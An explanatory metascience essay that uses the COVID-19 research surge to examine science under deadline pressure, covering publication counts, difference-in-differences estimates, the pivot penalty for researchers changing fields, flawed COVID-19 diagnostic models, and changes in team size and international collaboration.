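# The COVID-19 research surge as evidence about science done under a deadline

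## The pandemic research surge and how it can be studied

The COVID-19 research surge was the rapid growth of scientific work on a single new disease, starting in January 2020. Virologists, hospital doctors, economists, physicists and, later, automobile engineers took part. Together they published more than 700,000 items in four and a half years. Metascientists, who study empirically how researchers do, publish, fund and correct their work, have used the surge to find out what happens to science when a large share of scientists work in a hurry.

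The COVID-19 research surge also interests people who work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of them think that dangerous AI capabilities are close, and that their field therefore has little time and must take in many newcomers at once. They cannot yet know how their own effort will turn out, but the pandemic surge is over and has unusually good records. Whether it is a good guide to urgent alignment research is an open question.

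### From the genome to the end of the emergency

On 31 December 2019, the China office of the World Health Organization (WHO) picked up a notice from the Wuhan health authorities about cases of viral pneumonia (WHO, 2020). Scientists released the complete genetic sequence of the virus on 10 January, according to Science News' *This COVID-19 pandemic timeline shows how fast the coronavirus took over* (2020). From that day, laboratories could start designing a test or a vaccine without a sample of the virus. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

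Clinical trials began almost at once. Researchers registered the first COVID-19 trial on 23 January and had registered 991 by 1 April, according to *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic*. The first vaccine reached human testing 69 days after scientists identified the virus, compared with 25 months for SARS, the disease that a related coronavirus caused in 2003; *Pandemics are catalysts of scientific novelty* (Liu, Bu and colleagues, 2020) cites both figures. The most trustworthy trials are randomised, which means they assign treatments to participants by chance, so that a difference in how the groups fare can be attributed to the treatment. RECOVERY, a British randomised trial, enrolled 10,000 patients in two months, according to *Clinical trial research on COVID-19 in Germany*, and its organisers announced their first results in June 2020.

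Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, before the United States and the European Union did (Paton, 2020, *U.K. approves Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine and will start distributing it next week*). Russia and China had begun using vaccines earlier, before their large trials were over. The British decision was the first emergency authorisation to follow a worldwide late-stage trial (The Pharma Letter, *UK medicines regulator grants approval for first COVID-19 vaccine*). It came less than eleven months after the virus's genome sequence was published. The emergency lasted until May 2023, when WHO's advisory committee pointed to falling deaths and high immunity in the population, and the Director-General agreed that COVID-19 was now an "established and ongoing health issue" (WHO, 2023).

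### How many papers, how many people

Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues (2025) made the fullest count, in *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature*. They searched Scopus, Elsevier's bibliographic database, for items that mentioned the virus or the disease in the title, abstract or keywords. By 1 August 2024 they had found 718,660 items by 1,978,612 authors. In the peak month, September 2021, COVID-19 accounted for 4.7% of everything in the database, and the share stayed above 4% for another year before falling. They also looked at leading authors, defined as the top 2% of each subfield on a composite of citation measures. In 132 of the 174 subfields, at least a tenth of those still active published on COVID-19.

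Both headline totals need some care. An "item" is often not a research paper. In the preprint of the same study, *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce* (2024), 63% are ordinary articles and about one in eight is a letter, a note or an editorial. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, and Ioannidis and colleagues removed 38,641 COVID-19 preprints because the count already included the same work. An "author" is a Scopus profile, and one person sometimes has several. Ioannidis and colleagues therefore trust a narrower figure more, which counts only authors with at least five full papers in their career. Of these, 1,127,215 wrote on COVID-19, or 17% of all such authors who published anything in the period. The narrower figure leaves out students and other beginners, so the true number of people probably lies between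 the two figures, leaving aside journals that Scopus does not cover.

The number of COVID-19 papers counted depends on the database. For 2020, *One-year in* reports 106,993 publications in CORD-19, an open collection of coronavirus papers, and about 73,000 in Scopus. But no reasonable choice of database changes the order of magnitude. About 14,000, 10,000 and 7,000 established authors worked on H1N1 influenza, Zika and Ebola in their busiest years, whereas COVID-19 gained 245,000 in 2020 alone, according to the earlier count by Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*.

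Most of the two million people who published on COVID-19 stayed in their usual fields. In the 2021 count, only 28% of them published their COVID-19 work mainly outside the three subfields where they had published most. A surgeon who wrote about operating on infected patients, for example, became a COVID-19 author without leaving surgery. Nearly all were new to the disease, though, because few people had studied coronaviruses before. *The Pandemic Year 2020* counts 289 coronavirus articles for 2019 and 32,402 for 2020. The 28% figure does not show how far those who changed subfields moved or how the move affected their papers.

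Participation also varied widely between fields. By the end of July 2021, 37% of established authors in emergency and critical care medicine had published on COVID-19, and 21% in public health, but only 1.7% in physics and astronomy. All 174 subfields had at least one author who had published on it. John Ioannidis, the lead author of both counts, recalls in his essay *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* that the last subfield to join was automobile engineering, in the autumn of 2020. In the same essay, he calls most of the peer-reviewed COVID-19 literature low in quality.

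### A natural experiment

Metascientists cannot impose an emergency on half of the world's laboratories to see how urgency affects research. The next best thing is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people or fields but not others. The pandemic qualifies because, unlike an ordinary boom in a fashionable topic, it did not arise from the funding decisions and career incentives that metascientists study. It also mattered enormously to some fields, while others had little to contribute.

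The usual way to exploit such an event is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Here is an invented example, with papers per year:

| | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics close to COVID-19 | 100 | 170 | +70 |
| Topics far from COVID-19 | 200 | 210 | +10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +60 |

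Subtracting the growth in papers on distant topics from the growth in papers on close topics gives an estimated pandemic effect of 60 papers. This removes the growth that would have come anyway, which is included in the close topics' increase of 70. It also removes the permanent difference in size between the groups. Distant topics produced more papers in 2020, so comparing only that year's totals could suggest that the pandemic had held the close topics back. The estimate assumes that the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the pandemic. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether they grew alike in earlier years.

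Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research*, did this for the life sciences. They took 3.4 million papers from January 2018 to December 2020 and sorted them into about 19,000 topics, using the subject headings of PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. For each topic they worked out what share of its papers also carried a COVID-19 heading. In their main comparison a topic with more than 5% counted as affected. They then estimated, for the logarithm of output,

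ln(output) = constant + group + year + (group × year),

where the last term is the difference-in-differences. Output here means papers weighted by the standing of the journal. Between 2018 and 2019 the two groups grew at practically the same rate (a gap of −0.011, too small to distinguish from zero). In 2020 the gap jumped to 0.617. Since the scale is logarithmic, that means affected topics had about 85% more output than they would have had by following the rest.

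The figure is probably too high because of how the groups were drawn. COVID-19 headings did not exist before the outbreak, so a topic could only count as affected if people went on to write COVID-19 papers about it. That comes close to grouping topics by the outcome being measured. Riccaboni and Verginer also chose the 5% cut-off because it made the groups most alike before 2020, so the reassuring match in those years is partly a result of that choice. They report similar results with other cut-offs, which addresses the concern about the 5% cut-off better than the concern about how topics came to count as affected.

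Liu and colleagues instead used differences in when the pandemic reached each country to test whether research became more novel. They tracked the 50 countries with the most coronavirus papers, month by month over the same three years, and counted a country as affected from the month of its first confirmed case. They used a language model trained on biomedical text to measure the distance between the genes, diseases and other biological entities in each paper. A paper's novelty score was the share of its entity pairs that were unusually far apart. After a country's first case, its average score rose by 0.048, about half a standard deviation, with no sign of a difference beforehand.

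A reader trained in economics might reasonably be wary of relying on that comparison. Nearly all 50 countries had a confirmed case by the end of March 2020, so the unaffected group all but disappeared within weeks. Even before then, the group wasn't really unaffected, because a biologist in a country with no patients could read the genome on the same day as everyone else. The papers before 2020 were also about older coronaviruses, so part of the "novelty" may come from having a new virus to write about.

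### What the comparisons cannot separate

Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that the event did not affect, and the surge was so large that it left little research unaffected. Suppose that both groups in the invented table would have gained 30 papers without the pandemic, but the distant topics gained only 10 because some of their researchers moved to COVID-19. The pandemic then added 40 papers to the close topics and took 20 from the distant ones. The method still returns 60, because it combines the gain and the loss and cannot separate them. This concern applies to Riccaboni and Verginer's data, where output on the other topics grew by about a quarter in 2019 and then fell slightly in 2020.

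They read the slip as displacement, with COVID-19 research taking the place of other research, but lockdown could equally explain it. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2020, universities closed laboratories, schools sent children home to parents who were supposed to be working, and governments and foundations put new money into studying the disease. Funding for direct research activities alone had reached $14 billion by the end of June 2021, according to a tally cited by Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), who suspect that the money drew scientists in. Because urgency, disruption and money arrived together, any of the three may be the cause if papers from 2020 turn out to be hastier or teams smaller. The distinction matters for alignment research because a field can have urgency and new money without the disruption of a lockdown.

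Comparing COVID-19 researchers with other researchers over the same months helps separate the effect of working on the disease from that of lockdown, which both groups lived through. *Loss of New Ideas* (2021) does this by comparing publications, submissions, new projects and new collaborators in 2019 and 2020 for scientists who did and did not work on COVID-19. But scientists were not assigned to COVID-19 research at random, and those who took it up may have had more energy, fewer small children, or a project that lockdown had just ended. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020) explains why surveys that ask scientists to forecast their own output, year on year, do not isolate the pandemic's effect. The forecasts combine what had already happened with respondents' fears, how long they expected the disruption to last, and the trend they were on before.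 Publication lists also do not show whether an author gave up earlier work for COVID-19 or did both, a limit that Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledge for their author counts.

The plainest limit of this evidence is that it all comes from one pandemic. The standard errors are small because there are nineteen thousand topics, but they reflect only how topics differed from one another under this shock, not how a different emergency would have gone. Liu and colleagues find that novelty in coronavirus research also jumped around the time of SARS, which suggests the pattern may be general, though two coronaviruses are a weak basis for a rule about crises.

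### A deadline without a date

Researchers in 2020 had no fixed deadline. A treatment or vaccine would have been useful whenever it arrived, but more people died each week without one. When Britain authorised its first vaccine, 450 people a day were dying of COVID-19 there, or about 3,150 a week. The pharmacologist Andrew Hill gave the daily figure in a wire story, *UK first in the world to approve Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine*, to argue that the benefits of fast approval outweighed the potential risks. Approval a week earlier would not have prevented all of a week's deaths, since the first doses reach few people and take time to protect them, but even a small fraction is too many to accept for a week of paperwork.

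Under such a deadline, a late answer keeps much of its value, but a wrong one does harm for as long as doctors act on it. The best ways to save time were therefore those that cut waiting without weakening the evidence. The British regulator, the MHRA, describes one in *UK medicines regulator gives approval for first UK COVID-19 vaccine*. Its scientists began a "rolling review" of the data in October 2020 instead of waiting for a complete file. WHO made a similar choice when it launched its Solidarity trial on 18 March 2020. It enrolled patients from many countries in one randomised trial because it feared that many small ones would never settle which drugs worked. Statisticians can pool small trials afterwards in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the results of several studies of the same question, but the average is only as reliable as those studies.

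The pressure eased but did not fully lift. On the day the emergency ended, CIDRAP's *WHO ends COVID-19 public health emergency* quoted WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus as saying that COVID-19 had still killed someone every three minutes in the previous week, counting only reported deaths.

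## How researchers from other fields fared

Ioannidis and colleagues suspected that many of the researchers who wrote about COVID-19 lacked the background for it. A count of authors can't test this, because it doesn't show how far each author moved from their area of expertise or how good the resulting work was. Bibliographic records measure that distance fairly well, but they offer only proxies for quality. The most direct evidence of quality comes from reviewers who examined one body of pandemic work model by model, the machine-learning systems meant to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course.

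### Measuring a pivot

A researcher who changes topic usually starts citing different journals. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, use this to put a number on the move, which they call a pivot. For each paper they count how often it cites each journal, and they compare those counts with the author's citations over the previous three years. The pivot size is

pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of counts.

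Cosine similarity is 1 when an author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 when the old and new references have no journal in common. Here is an invented author who used to cite journals A and B and now cites mostly C:

| Journal | Citations in earlier papers | Citations in the new paper |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 8 |

Multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding the results gives 8×2 + 2×0 + 0×8 = 16. The similarity is this sum divided by the product of the two columns' lengths, where a column's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. Both lengths are √68, so the similarity is 16/68, or about 0.24, and the pivot size is about 0.76. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues take the average over the team.

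Three cases from 2020 show the range of pivot sizes, which measure how far a paper departs from a researcher's earlier work. A researcher who had isolated viruses from bats and studied a coronavirus in Ethiopian camels wrote about isolating the new virus, a pivot of 0.18. Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. The third, who had mostly published on urban crime, wrote about forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95.

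The crime researcher was more familiar with epidemics than the pivot size of 0.95 suggests. One of the researcher's earlier papers dealt with viral processes on networks, and another fitted crime data with "self-exciting" models, in which each event makes further events more likely, much as each infection does. Pivot size measures a change of literature, and researchers can use the same mathematics in different literatures.

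### The penalty in 2020

Hill and colleagues calculated pivot sizes for 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020. They call a paper a hit if it ranks in the top 5% of its field and year by citations. In 93.5% of fields, hits become rarer as pivots grow, a pattern known as the pivot penalty. On average, papers with the smallest pivots receive about 30% more citations than normal for their field and year, while those with the largest receive about 55% fewer.

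The tenth of papers with the smallest pivots were three to seven times as likely to be highly cited as the tenth with the largest, at thresholds from the top 10% of citations to the top 0.1%. These data don't support defending outsiders as a gamble that produces many failures and the occasional breakthrough. Papers with large pivots did more often combine journals that researchers rarely cite together, which is a kind of novelty, but they tended to lack the grounding in familiar combinations that usually accompanies it in highly cited work.

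Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers from 2020 with COVID-19 in the title or abstract. They estimated each paper's impact from its journal, because the papers had not had time to collect many citations. A paper's "expected hit rate" is the average share of its journal's papers that became hits between 2000 and 2019. If 12% of a journal's earlier papers were hits, every COVID-19 paper in it has an expected hit rate of 12%, regardless of its quality.

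Scientists in all fields made large jumps from their earlier work to study COVID-19, Hill and colleagues reported in the first version of *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (2021). Larger pivots still carried a penalty during the emergency, with the expected hit rate of COVID-19 papers falling steeply as pivots grew. The rate also fell with pivot size among other papers from 2020.

The overall pattern is a poor guide to any single field. When Hill and colleagues estimated the slope separately by field, it was negative for COVID-19 papers in only 59.5% of 111 fields, compared with 89.5% of 149 fields for other papers in 2020. They included fields with as few as 20 papers, so many of the COVID-19 slopes must be noisy, and noise alone would pull the share of negative slopes towards half. Still, the evidence does not show that outsiders did worse in every discipline during the pandemic.

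Larger teams, new co-authors, grants and experience did not remove the penalty. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors did better overall, but within each kind of team the expected hit rate still fell as the pivot grew. It also fell both with and without a grant, although at every pivot size COVID-19 papers were less likely to acknowledge one. Career stage made little difference. Among papers from 2010, the penalty appeared both in an author's first three years and after ten.

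### Reputation or missing expertise

Papers do worse when their authors have moved to a new field. This may be because the newcomers know too little, or because editors and readers don't know them. The reason matters because a field short of time would want to train newcomers who know too little or pair them with specialists, while those who are merely unknown only need a fair reading.

Researchers who pivot often may also be cited less whatever they write. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing each researcher's papers with one another. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, moving from the smallest possible pivot to the largest lowered the chance of a hit by 7.5 percentage points across all papers, but by only 4.1 points among papers by the same person. So a little under half of the raw penalty in that sample came from differences between researchers. Selection may have worked differently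 in the pandemic. In 83% of fields, researchers who wrote on COVID-19 had a stronger citation record than colleagues who did not, so it is hard to attribute the penalty to weak researchers rushing in.

To test whether reputation explained the penalty, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author in the same journal. If the penalty arose because a new community had never heard of the author, it should shrink a lot when the journal stays the same. It became 26% less steep, going from 4.1 points to 3.1. That suggests reputation explains a minor part of the penalty, though the comparison doesn't fully isolate its effect. A general science journal has readers in many fields, so two papers in it may reach quite different people. Editors also judged both papers good enough for the same journal, so the comparison removes some differences in quality as well as in audience.

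Academic reputation should matter less for patents. Hill and colleagues compare the technology classes of the patents that an inventor cites, and they find a penalty for larger pivots in 91.3% of 127 patent classes. Patents with larger pivots also had a lower market value, which economists estimate from the owner's share price on the day the patent issues. Investors presumably care little whether an inventor is well known among specialists, but they may doubt that a company can make and sell something outside its usual business. In that case, the lower value would reflect the company's lack of experience more than the inventor's.

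The researchers in all these comparisons had chosen to move, or an employer had chosen for them. Hill and colleagues got closer to an experiment by studying retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper as unreliable. A retraction damages a line of research and can push people who were building on it to work on something else. The team compared 18,505 authors who had cited a paper at least twice before its retraction, excluding the paper's own authors, with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retractions, the affected authors' average pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points.

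Pivoting probably doesn't explain all of that fall. Dividing 0.7 points by 0.037 implies a loss of about 19 points for a full pivot, more than four times the within-person figure of 4.1. Researchers who are forced to move may do much worse than those who choose to. But a retraction can also hurt researchers who stay put, since their half-finished projects may have lost their basis and readers may distrust the whole topic. Hill and colleagues note that the retraction may reduce citations to the researchers' earlier papers too, which would hide some of the decline.

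Retractions are also a doubtful stand-in for COVID-19, because they push researchers out of a discredited topic, whereas the pandemic offered funding and readers to those who moved into a new one. Hill and colleagues do not claim to have a natural experiment for COVID-19 itself, because it affected all of science at once.

The evidence is similar for people who have hardly any reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes face an admissions penalty if they apply outside their own discipline. Those who get in are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional research. This suggests a real gap in training, or at least a poor fit. Yet the admissions penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline. The study calls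 this result suggestive. The letter may reassure a sceptical committee, or applicants who know such a person may have learned more of the subject.

Missing expertise explains the results better than reputation does, mainly because the penalty persists where reputation should matter less. Nobody has measured how much of the pandemic penalty comes from each. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, reviewed the paper under an earlier title in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The reviewer thought that the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention and that slow rewards, changing journal preferences or sorting references by journal instead of field might explain some of the pattern. Hill and colleagues have decent answers to two of these points. The penalty is similar whether they count citations over two, five or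 ten years, and it remains when they sort references into 154 fields instead of thousands of journals. Changing journal preferences are harder to dismiss, especially for 2020, when the journal a paper appeared in was the only measure of its success.

### What journal placement leaves out

A paper can be widely cited or appear in a good journal and still be wrong. Researchers cite papers to refute them as well as to build on them, and a mistaken paper on a frightening disease can collect many citations from researchers refuting it. Journal placement is an even less direct sign of correctness, because it shows only that editors accepted the paper in a year when they had unusually many to judge and little time.

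A paper can also be useful without being cited much. Suppose a hospital statistician shows in April 2020 that a popular test misses a third of cases. The paper might get few citations once better tests arrive, and still have spared many patients a wrong diagnosis in May. Hill and colleagues do look at one practical use, whether later patents cite a paper, and papers with large pivots do worse on that measure too. But because patents cover inventions, it would miss the statistician's warning.

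The penalty also makes the wrong comparison for deciding whether outsiders should have joined in. A paper by the crime researcher on forecasting COVID-19 might appear in a less prominent journal than another paper on crime would have, but it might still be more valuable to the public. Somebody would have to examine the papers themselves to judge whether they helped or wasted the time of people who had to read and check them.

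### Models for diagnosing COVID-19

In early 2020 many hospitals could not test everyone they suspected of having COVID-19, and results could be slow. Chest X-rays and CT scans were quicker to get, and machine learning was good at sorting images. Computer scientists seemed able to contribute quickly by writing programs that recognised the disease on a scan, or predicted from blood tests and age which patients would get worse.

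Researchers from other fields, like others, produced models quickly. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) began a "living" review, which its authors keep updating. Their searches up to 24 March 2020 found 31 models. By 7 April, less than three months after the virus's genome was released, they had screened 4,909 titles and found 66 models. Of these, 47 were for diagnosis (34 of them using medical images), 16 predicted how patients would fare, and three estimated the risk of hospital admission in the general population.

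Many of the models had excellent reported performance. Wynants and colleagues give it mostly as a C index, which measures how well a model ranks people with the outcome above people without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The diagnostic models ranged from 0.65 to more than 0.99. At least two reviewers checked each study for bias using a standard checklist, and they rated every model at high or unclear risk. They recommended none for use. A high risk of bias means that the study's design gave little reason to believe the reported performance, which was probably too high. It does not mean that anyone had shown the model to fail.

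One model in the review's tables was meant to predict severe disease in children. Its developers built it with data from 105 patients, only eight of them severely ill, and tested it on the same patients. It got a perfect score, but with so few cases a model can fit the quirks of those eight children, a problem known as overfitting. Another system, for recognising COVID-19 on CT scans, scored 0.996 in a test where the infected patients were Chinese and the uninfected ones American, so the score could reflect differences between scanners rather than signs of the disease.

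Other errors were less visible. Some teams excluded patients who were still in hospital when the study ended, because their outcomes weren't yet known. This left only people who had recovered or died quickly, and a doctor can't know in advance which patients those will be. Few teams checked calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk of death will die. A model can rank patients well and still greatly overestimate or underestimate their risks, which matters when a doctor has to decide whether to send someone home.

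Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, focused on models that used X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies from 2020 and kept 415 after a first screening, but only 62 of those passed a basic quality check. They judged none of the models in those 62 studies to be of potential clinical use. A later overview, *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, attributes that verdict to datasets that were too small or too mixed, poorly combined data, and too little validation.

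*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* shows how mixing datasets spoils a model. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained X-ray models the way recent studies had, and the models owed most of their performance to shortcuts, image features that happen to go with the diagnosis but have nothing to do with the lungs. One cause was that the positive and negative images came from separate datasets. If every infected patient's X-ray comes from one hospital and every healthy patient's from another, the easiest way to sort them is to learn what each hospital's images look like.

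Such a model usually fails at a third hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that a test on outside data may miss the problem, since the outside images can contain the same shortcuts. Duplicate images can also make a model look better than it is. When teams combine overlapping public collections, the same scan can end up in both the training data and the test data, which inflates the model's test score.

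*From Hume to Wuhan* argues that the people who did this work lacked knowledge of the medical domain and so posed the problem badly. This is plausible for the X-ray models, because a radiologist would probably ask where the healthy patients came from. But neither Roberts and colleagues nor Wynants and colleagues report results by professional background, so their counts cannot show that outsiders did worse than specialists. Overfitting to eight sick children is a statistical mistake that an experienced lung doctor can make as easily as a programmer. Many teams seem to have lacked both someone who knew the disease and someone who knew the statistics.

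The models improved somewhat as the data improved. One update of the living review *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid 19* covered 232 models, and a later one covered 731 new models or validations. Of these, 606 predicted who would fall ill or how patients would fare. The reviewers rated 29 of the 606 at low risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 545 at high risk, and the most common fault was too small a sample. By then the reviewers had stopped following new diagnostic models, because ordinary tests for the virus were widely available after the summer of 2020. For many of the scan-reading programs, the need had passed before anyone produced a useful version.

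A separate review, *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation*, reached much the same result for scores that predict how a patient will fare. Of the 49 scores it examined in depth, it found five at low risk of bias and recommended only one for clinical use so far, the 4C Mortality Score, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying. All of these findings concern models built for one disease, many of them within months of its appearance, so they do not show what medical AI can do now.

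### Outsiders who were right

The best-known success by outsiders concerned how the virus travels. In March 2020 WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne and spread mainly through droplets, which soon fall to the ground. Scientists who study aerosols, the fine particles that hang in the air, disagreed. Many of them were physicists or engineers who had spent years measuring how particles move through rooms. In July 2020 the physicist Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, a specialist in airborne infection, published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne spread. WHO acknowledged within days that it could not rule this out, and during 2021 its public advice moved towards their position. The dispute had practical consequences because concern about aerosols leads people to open windows as a precaution, rather than just wash their hands and keep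 a short distance as they would for droplets.

Aerosol scientists already studied how particles move through air before they took up COVID-19. A physicist writing about virus particles drifting across a classroom can cite largely the same journals as in earlier work on smoke or dust, so the pivot could be small even though the disease was unfamiliar. These scientists also knew something about indoor air that the medical authorities had got wrong. Many developers of scan-reading programs, by contrast, took up a problem whose pitfalls biostatisticians and radiologists already knew. The contrast is a reason to ask what relevant knowledge newcomers bring, as well as how far the problem is from their usual work. However, aerosol science is a single case, and it is famous because the outsiders turned out to be right. Physicists and engineers who were just as confident about COVID-19 but wrong have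 received less attention.

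## Team size and international collaboration

Many of the teams that built programs to read medical scans needed a radiologist or a statistician. Finding one takes time, and so does working with a stranger, especially one in another country. A research group in a hurry can stay small and rely on people it knows, or it can look for people with the skills it lacks. Studies of co-authorship in 2020 appear to show that scientists did both.

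### Smaller teams, at least in journals

*Consolidation in a crisis* (Fry, Cai et al., 2020) compared coronavirus research from 2018 and 2019 with work that appeared between 1 January and 23 April 2020. Papers from the earlier period averaged 7.1 authors, and journal papers from 2020 averaged 6.4. The share of papers with authors in more than one country fell from 42% to 35%, or to 31% if the 2020 figure includes preprints.

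Fry and colleagues had predicted smaller teams and less international collaboration, because working together takes more time and effort as teams grow and their members are farther apart. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so going from six members to eight nearly doubles the number of pairs, from 15 to 28. Partners abroad are also harder to find and to talk to. A two-month search for the right partner may be worthwhile in ordinary times, but two months was a long time in March 2020. Urgent work should therefore rely on small teams and existing ties.

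The preprints don't fit this explanation well. Posting a preprint is the fastest way to publish, so if urgency kept teams small, preprints should have had the smallest teams. But with preprints included, the 2020 average was 7.8 authors, more than before the pandemic, so the preprints alone averaged almost ten. Fry and colleagues suggest that large teams take longer to produce results, so more of their work was still at the preprint stage. Alternatively, journals may have been printing many letters and editorials, which need few authors, while preprint servers mostly carried full studies. In that case, some of the fall in team size reflects what journals chose to print more than how scientists worked.

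### The rest of 2020

The same group of researchers followed coronavirus papers through the year. *One-year in*, which leaves out preprints, gives these averages by quarter:

| | 2018–2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 7.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| International share, all papers | 32% | 19% | 21% | 23% | 23% |
| International share, US papers | 49% | 39% | 32% | 32% | 31% |
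| International share, European papers | 56% | 35% | 33% | 35% | 35% |
| International share, Chinese papers | 29% | 21% | 25% | 31% | 32% |

Average team size was back to normal by the end of the year, but the typical team size may not have been. The standard deviation, which measures how widely team sizes vary, rose from under 6 before the pandemic to 32 in the last quarter. A few papers with very long author lists can raise both the average and the standard deviation. For example, ninety-nine papers with six authors each and one with 184 also average 7.8. Using a different set of papers, Cai, Fry and Wagner (2021), in *International collaboration during the COVID-19 crisis*, found that the average had not recovered by early October, when it was 6.3, compared with 7.6 before the pandemic.

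International collaboration did not recover in 2020, except in China. *How the scientific community responded to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a separate count of 159,132 publications, also found that about a fifth were international. Some early studies had different results. Lee and Haupt, whose work Liu and colleagues review, found that 34% of COVID-19 articles up to early May 2020 were international, a higher share than among other articles from the same months. Liu and colleagues attribute such conflicts to differences in databases, methods and periods. The choice of papers also affects the results. For 2018 and 2019, Fry and colleagues put the international share at 42%, while Cai and colleagues put it at 31%. Comparisons within a single study are safer, and in the studies by this group, the international share fell by between six and eleven percentage points.

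Liu and colleagues reached a similar figure with the difference-in-differences design they used for novelty. After a country's first confirmed case, the international share of its coronavirus papers fell by 6.3 percentage points. The share fell further in months with more cases and deaths. This estimate has the same weakness as the one for novelty, because the comparison group soon almost disappeared.

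The difficulty of coordinating across borders is only one possible reason for the fall in the international share of papers. Travel bans also kept potential partners from meeting. The subject matter changed too. *One-year in* found that single-country papers dealt more with patient care and international papers more with basic science. Doctors describing their own patients have little need for a co-author abroad, so a surge in such papers would lower the international share even if virologists kept all their foreign partners.

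Two findings suggest that distance was not the main obstacle to international collaboration. Among papers with authors in more than one country, Cai and colleagues found that the average number of countries rose from 2.5 to 2.8 by the autumn, although the number of authors fell from 9.6 to 8.1. *One-year in* reports that distance between countries discouraged joint papers less than it had before the pandemic. This makes sense if researchers were meeting nearby colleagues by video, as they did distant ones.

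### The United States and China

The United States and China were each other's most important partners in coronavirus research before 2020. In the first months of the pandemic, papers with authors in both countries rose from 3.6% to 4.9% of all coronavirus research, according to Fry and colleagues, who described the relationship as stronger. By the summer it seemed to have weakened. The first three rows below come from Cai and colleagues, who counted only journal papers. The last two are the joint papers divided by each country's output.

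| | 2018–2019 | 1 Jan–8 Apr 2020 | 9 Apr–12 Jul | 13 Jul–5 Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US–China papers, share of all papers | 3.8% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Papers with Chinese authors, share of all papers | 24% | 47% | 18% | 16% |
| Papers with US authors, share of all papers | 34% | 23% | 32% | 33% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 16% | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| Joint papers as a share of US papers | 11% | 21% | 8% | 8% |

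Joint papers by Chinese and American authors became more common at first and then less common, mostly because China initially produced nearly half of the world's coronavirus papers and its share later dropped. During the rise, Chinese authors were less likely to have an American co-author than before the pandemic. By the time joint papers declined, Chinese authors were working with Americans about as often as they had before the pandemic.

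Two political causes have been suggested for the later decline. In April 2020 the Chinese government began to require central review of COVID-19 articles, which Times Higher Education's *Question over political control as Covid collaboration falls back* reports as a possible obstacle. (*One-year in* describes the rule as covering only work on the origins of the virus.) Caroline Wagner, who co-wrote both follow-up studies, also pointed to the US government's scrutiny of Chinese researchers, according to Medical Xpress (2021). If either had driven Chinese scientists away from American partners in particular, joint papers should have become a smaller share of Chinese papers, and by October they had not. The review rule may still have held down the total number of Chinese papers. But China's cases had also fallen, and in most of the countries that Cai and colleagues followed, output rose and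 fell with infections. Papers published by October may also be too early to show a drop in collaboration that began in the spring.

Poorer countries played little part in the early work. Researchers based outside China, Europe and the mostly rich countries of the OECD contributed to 15% of coronavirus papers before the pandemic and 11% in its first months, according to Fry and colleagues. The contribution of low-income countries then grew during 2020 but remained small.

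### New partners in familiar countries

The fall in international work suggests that scientists retreated to people they knew. A researcher interviewed in Science|Business' *Global in reach, local in practice* said that people under stress turn to those they have worked with before. But scientists who worked on COVID-19 also wrote with an unusual number of new people. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021), the published version of *Loss of New Ideas*, examined 9.5 million articles and preprints from 2019 and 2020. Compared with 2019, the share of author pairs writing together for the first time rose by roughly 40% on COVID-19 papers and fell by about 5% on other papers.

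These results are compatible because Fry and colleagues measured ties between countries, while Gao and colleagues measured ties between people. If two doctors in Boston who have never met write a paper together, they form a new pair and add to the domestic share. If a virologist in Wuhan writes with a stranger in Texas, they also form a new pair, but in the national statistics they add to the US-China partnership, which was already the strongest in the field.

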